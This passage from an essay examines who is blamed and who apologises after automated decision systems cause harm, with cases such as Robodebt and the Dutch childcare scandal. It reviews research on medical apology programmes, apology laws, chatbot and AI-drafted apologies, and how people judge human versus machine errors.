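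In every case someone noticed the error, and in at least three cases they noticed it well before the harm ended. These people had what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but not the causal power to stop the system. The people who had that power either never heard the warning or didn't act on it. Experiments on how many mistakes reviewers catch don't measure this problem. An agency's reviewers could catch twice as many errors and change very little if each one leads only to the correction of a single file.

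Large organisations receive many warnings, most of which turn out to be mistaken or unimportant, and a commander can't stop an operation over every note in a database. This is a much better excuse for missing an analyst's comment in an unconnected system than for ignoring a long run of tribunal decisions against the same calculation. Somebody has to count the warnings, and the Australian commission's recommendations on staff feedback and tribunal decisions would assign people to do so.

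### What would have gone wrong without the machines

Officials could have made the Robodebt error without automation. They had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, and Morrison said the evidence given to the NACC supported his account of a longstanding practice. People decided to treat an average as proof of a debt, and this would have been unlawful even if officials had done all the sums by hand. But at 20,000 files a year, they would have needed 22 years to reach the roughly 440,000 people caught up in the scheme, and some officials would surely have asked for a payslip.

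The Dutch scandal depended even less on its program. Officials and judges required a full year's repayment over a small mistake, which would have ruined families however the authority had chosen them. The risk model helped determine which families suffered, and it made the discrimination harder to see because nobody could tell a parent why she had been selected.

Insurers refused care long before they had forecasting programs, and they reverse most of the refusals that patients appeal, whether or not nH Predict was involved. But the alleged target depended on the program, because without a forecast managers couldn't discipline staff for departing from it. Of the four harms, this may be the one the program contributed to most, even though people set the target.

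The Minab error has a close precedent from before such software. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but relied on outdated maps and databases that didn't show where the embassy was. Stale records were a problem before Maven, though Maven may have helped planners act on more records in less time. After Belgrade, President Clinton apologised within days, the United States paid the victims' families, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others. The response to Minab has been far worse even though the faults were much alike, and the use of Maven doesn't explain the difference.

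None of the four cases fits Matthias's argument about machines whose actions nobody could have predicted. The Dutch model learned as it went along, but the tax authority could have measured whom it flagged. In each case, somebody chose a rule, a target or a pace, and could have found out how it would affect people. These people have mostly escaped blame for ordinary reasons, such as secrecy, divided departments, cautious lawyers and officials who lied.

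Apologies have reached the victims unevenly too. Morrison, who had chosen the policy, apologised for it only vaguely, and the plain condemnations came from ministers who had not chosen it. Rutte comes closest to a decision-maker who apologised for what his own government did, though he had approved a policy and not the treatment of any particular family. The officials who handled the files are almost entirely missing from these accounts. Palmen, who now deals with the parents on the State's behalf, had correctly advised against what the authority did, so she can't offer them an admission of her own error. The people who ignored her advice now have other jobs.

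## What an apology or a human response does for people who were harmed

The Dutch parents received compensation and the government resigned, but nobody seems to have tested whether an admission from the officials who made the mistakes would have helped them. Psychologists credit apologies with restoring trust and making people more willing to reconcile, according to Szanton (2025), a paper on responses to prejudice. Hospitals allow a stricter test of these benefits, because doctors often have to face the patients they hurt and insurers record who sued.

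### The hospital that admitted its mistakes

Until 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually handed malpractice claims to defence lawyers. It then began investigating each claim. If it found a medical error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found none, it explained why and fought the claim. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 a month per 100,000 hospital stays and outpatient visits before the change to 4.52 once the programme was fully running in 2003. Lawsuits fell by a larger proportion, from 2.13 to 0.75, and their average cost fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. The typical time to settle a claim fell from about sixteen months to a little under a year.

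These results should reassure anyone who fears that admitting a mistake invites lawsuits, but they don't show that the admissions caused the fall. Kachalia and colleagues had no similar hospital to compare with Michigan's, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. The state legislature had capped some damages in 1994 and made patients give notice before suing. The hospital's own forecasters had expected the rate of claims to stay steady, and the actual rate was more than a quarter lower. This is some evidence that the admissions helped, but weaker evidence than a comparison with another hospital would have given.

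The hospital also changed several things at once. It offered money, investigated faster and linked the investigations to its safety work. It usually settled claims in its own name, so its doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments and had less to lose by admitting mistakes. Staff reported 2,660 incidents in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. This is consistent with people becoming less afraid to report, although the rise began before the programme did. The study therefore shows what might follow from all the changes together, and can't isolate the effect of apologising.

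It is also unclear how much patients gained. The hospital paid compensation in about half of the claims it closed before the change, or 53 a year, and in 43 per cent afterwards, or 32 a year. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that there may have been fewer injuries, or that patients were satisfied with honesty and an apology. Some patients who were due compensation may also have settled for an apology alone.

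### Laws that protect an apology

Legislators in thirty-nine American states have barred patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, hoping that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested the laws' effect on lawsuits with a large insurer's records, which covered about 90 per cent of the doctors in one medical specialty from 2004 to 2011. For doctors who performed surgery, the laws reduced neither the number of lawsuits nor the average payment. For those who didn't, the laws increased the average payment and raised the chance of a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average.

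By contrast, an earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that payments to patients were 13 per cent, or about $32,000, lower in states with an apology law, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Their data came from the national database, which leaves out every claim that ended without payment. The insurer's records include those claims, so they are better evidence of how often patients sue, but they cover a single specialty, which the researchers couldn't name for confidentiality reasons.

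McMichael and colleagues think their result fits the explanation that an apology tells patients something they didn't know. Someone whose operation goes wrong usually notices, but someone whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not. In an invented example, if doctors harm 100 patients by mistake and only 20 suspect it, apologizing could alert the other 80.

| What the patients get | Patients who know of the mistake | Share of those who sue | Lawsuits |
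|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| An apology | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| An apology and an offer of fair compensation | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The apology makes each patient who knows about the mistake much less likely to sue, but lawsuits still rise by half because 80 more people know about it. Adding compensation brings lawsuits below their original number. The Michigan results and the apology-law results could therefore both be right.

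This also weakens Larry Van Horn's conclusion, reported in Claims Journal (2019), that "people sue for money" and that saying sorry isn't enough. He may be right about many patients. But if apologies both soothe and inform people, a rise in lawsuits doesn't show that the apologies failed to soothe. The rise may not be bad for patients either, since without an apology some of the 80 would have had a good claim and never made it. McMichael and colleagues advise doctors not to apologise outside a formal disclosure programme. That is sensible advice for limiting a doctor's liability, but patients have no reason to welcome it.

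### Apologies from machines

Fear of a lawsuit doesn't stop a machine from apologising, so its designers can make it apologise as often as they like. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots only echo the kinds of things people say, and they call the resulting apologies "bullshit". Experiments can address the separate question of whether these apologies do anything for the people who receive them.

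In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving, cited an article that didn't exist, or gave a confusing time for a booking. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. One kind just said sorry, another also explained the cause of the mistake, and a third also acknowledged the trouble it might have caused. Overall, people preferred the explanation and liked the bare apology least. For the careers advice, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm, partly because the explanation, which blamed the training data, sounded like an excuse. For the invented article, they had no clear preference.

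Most participants who commented on what chatbots are like said that they lacked human qualities such as emotion. Participants who thought chatbots were less able to think and understand were more likely to choose the apology about harm. People can evidently like the wording of an apology without believing that anyone feels sorry. But Ashktorab and colleagues compared apologies only with one another. In every case, the chatbot corrected its mistake and the imaginary user ended up satisfied. The experiment therefore tested which wording people prefer, not whether an apology is better than a plain correction.

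Other researchers have measured effects on trust, with mixed results. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes an early experiment in which an apology made a system likeable again but did less to restore people's belief in its intelligence. That seems reasonable, because apologizing doesn't make a system more competent. The review also points out that too much trust in a machine can put its users at risk. If the agency's program sent the woman a charming apology but kept matching people by name and birth date, she would be better off trusting it less. An explanation would help her more, since she could then send the agency her identifying number.

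Warm language from a machine can also backfire. *When customers know it's AI* describes an experiment in which people read identical replies to complaints about food deliveries. They thought AI competent at routine problems, but reacted badly to its human-like language when the complaint was emotional, especially once they knew an AI had written it. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* reports an experiment in which 464 people found apologies by a human author more sincere.

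### Remorse with help from a chatbot

If an agency has an official sign an apology that a chatbot drafted, the recipient may doubt that the apology is really the official's, even if he means every word. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies of an imaginary conflict at work. People thought an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had used AI tools. Admitting this didn't help. Using only one of the three tools on offer did no harm, perhaps because readers assumed the thought behind the message was still the writer's own.

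Judges have begun to encounter apologies written with AI. In Christchurch, New Zealand, a woman who had burned down her rented home and bitten a police officer sent apology letters to the court and her victims. Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to write a letter expressing remorse, and recognised hers in the results. The Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* quotes him as saying that this "undermines the sentiments". According to Landymore's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*, he reduced her sentence by 5 per cent for remorse, instead of the 10 per cent her lawyer had requested, and sent her to prison for 27 months.

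Castanet's *Judge suspects Kelowna prolific offender used AI to write court apology* reports that Justice Briana Hardwick, a Canadian judge, strongly suspected a repeat offender of using AI to write his statement but accepted the sentiment as his own. She was more troubled that he had broken earlier promises to reform. Her approach seems fairer to people who write badly, and past conduct is better evidence of remorse than prose style. Victims might still want to know that the offender had spent an hour thinking about them, and a letter no longer proves that.

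Forgiveness is also hard to convey through a machine. At a manslaughter sentencing in Arizona, the victim's family played an AI recreation of the dead man, which expressed forgiveness in words his sister had imagined for him. The judge praised it, treated the forgiveness as genuinely the victim's and imposed ten and a half years. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the Arizona Court of Appeals cancelled the sentence on 30 September 2026 and ordered a new one. The court held that disclosing that the video was artificial didn't solve the problem, because the victim had never made those statements. The judge was moved even though he knew he was watching an AI, so knowing the source doesn't always protect people from the effect.

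### The same reply from a person or an AI

Rubin, Li and colleagues' *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) tested how much it matters who people think is replying to them. Participants described a recent emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed that another participant had written theirs. Across nine studies with 6,282 people, those who believed a human had replied found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than from those that showed understanding.

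People rated replies modestly higher when they believed a human had written them. In the first study, a randomly chosen person who believed this would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who believed the author was an AI roughly 60 per cent of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, and found a somewhat larger effect. Both groups rated the replies above eight out of ten, and the gap was less than a point, so people valued an AI's sympathy a good deal even when they knew its source. Even so, Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that people were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply.

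None of the participants was hearing from someone who had wronged them, so these results are only indirect evidence about apologies. They suggest that part of the comfort comes from believing that somebody cared, a belief that was false here. An agency could exploit this by signing a person's name to letters that nobody had read. That would be a deception, and although people might feel better for a while, the effect would probably fade. Rubin and colleagues found that people valued a supposedly human reply less when they merely suspected AI involvement. As more agencies do this, people will also value sincere letters from officials less.

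### Whether people forgive humans more

An official's apology would have another advantage if people forgave humans more readily than machines. The technology writer Om Malik argued in April 2026 that they do, after companies attributed a run of security failures to human error. In one, the AI company Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its own code. Malik wrote that we forgive human error "as if it were weather" and treat machine error "as if it were heresy". He cited research suggesting that people judge machines' failures more severely because they expect machines to be perfect, and that customers get angrier at a self-service machine that makes a mistake than at an employee who does.

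César Hidalgo and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021). They wrote dozens of scenarios in which either a human or a machine did the same thing, and showed each participant only one version. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the harm they caused. In one scenario, a politician or an algorithm gambled on saving a whole town from a tsunami and failed, and participants judged the algorithm more harshly. The politician presumably got credit for meaning well. But intentions can also count against a person, and participants were often harder on the human when the scenario involved unfair treatment, such as discrimination.

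People may well forgive a caseworker who misreads a date of birth more readily than a program that wrongly merges two records. But they would probably condemn an official who singled out families by nationality more than a model that did so, as the Dutch risk model did.

In eight experiments, the marketing researchers Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human's. Their paper, *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), attributes this to people's belief that an algorithm has less of a mind and so is less responsible for the harm. The difference shrank when the algorithm seemed more human. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also warned marketers to be careful about publicising human supervision after such an error, and a company that follows this advice will say little about the people who were supposed to be in charge.

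These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. Hidalgo and colleagues asked people to judge the person or machine that had acted, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi asked how people felt about the company behind the action. Someone can think that a program did something terrible and still blame its owner less than if an employee had done it. One of the studies Malik cites found that people both blame and forgive humans more than machines. This doesn't show that people are lenient towards humans, because forgiving somebody requires blaming them first.

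### "Human error" as the end of an inquiry

Malik soon changed his mind about part of his argument. Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation, which studies how software systems fail, wrote a long reply, and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, objected by email. In *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors*, Malik (2026) summarises Nash's argument that we don't really forgive human error, but use the label to close an investigation, usually by making a scapegoat of an operator, and so never look at what was wrong with the system. People who hold this view think "human error" is a "stop-sign" and the category itself is the problem.

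A reader who had investigated mining accidents commented that his team would never have accepted "he put his arm in a machine" as the explanation for a worker's injury. If the machine had no guard, they would ask whether someone had removed it, and then whether the guard had made the job too difficult or nobody had paid for a better one.

The agency could easily end its inquiry too early. In its notice, it might tell the woman that a reviewer failed to spot the mistake and apologise for this human error. That would be true and would sound like taking responsibility, but the reviewer could hardly have spotted the mistake, and the program would go on merging other people's files. Blaming an algorithm can also end an inquiry too early, since people chose its matching rule and decided not to test it. Given what Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found, a company may prefer to blame the algorithm.

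Nash's objection could go too far if it led people to blame every mistake on circumstances. But in the mining case, asking why the guard was missing may reveal that a manager refused to pay for it, and he may deserve more blame than the worker. Such an inquiry also improves the apology, because someone who doesn't know what went wrong can only apologise in general terms. In Michigan, the investigation came before the admission of fault.

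### People who never ask for an apology

When researchers ask patients what they want, many describe something close to Michigan's programme. *The right to be informed and fear of disclosure* reports that patients at an Italian cancer centre expected the doctor and the hospital to admit a mistake and take steps to prevent another. *The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals*, a review of such interviews, reports that staff often hold back because they think honesty will lead to a lawsuit. Staff in one British study, however, thought patients were more understanding when told the truth. Patients' answers don't tell us how they will behave, since someone may sincerely want only an explanation and then sue when she finds she can't go back to work.

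Since 2014, English law has imposed a duty of candour on health care providers. After certain serious incidents, they must tell the patient what happened and apologise, whether or not the patient has complained. The regulation defines an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret, so a provider can comply without accepting blame. According to *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, the effect of candour on the cost of claims is not well understood. The duty applies regardless, so a hospital couldn't excuse itself by showing that its patients would have been calmer, or less likely to sue, if they had never found out.

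The agency could test how best to tell people that a notice they received was false. It could randomly assign them to get a letter or a call from the manager, then check a year later how many in each group are still claiming benefits they are entitled to. It would be wrong to leave a comparison group without an explanation, because everyone in it would be owed one.

Some of the 1,000 people who received false notices will have paid without ever contacting the agency. The agency owes them an apology even though they haven't asked for one. If it keeps quiet, they won't complain or sue, so its figures will look better than if it had told them. To find these people, somebody has to treat the woman's complaint as more than one reviewer's mistake, notice the missing identifying number and search for everyone whose record the program merged in the same way. Even if the search found all 1,000, ten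 reviewers could give each person a 15-minute call in a little over three working days.
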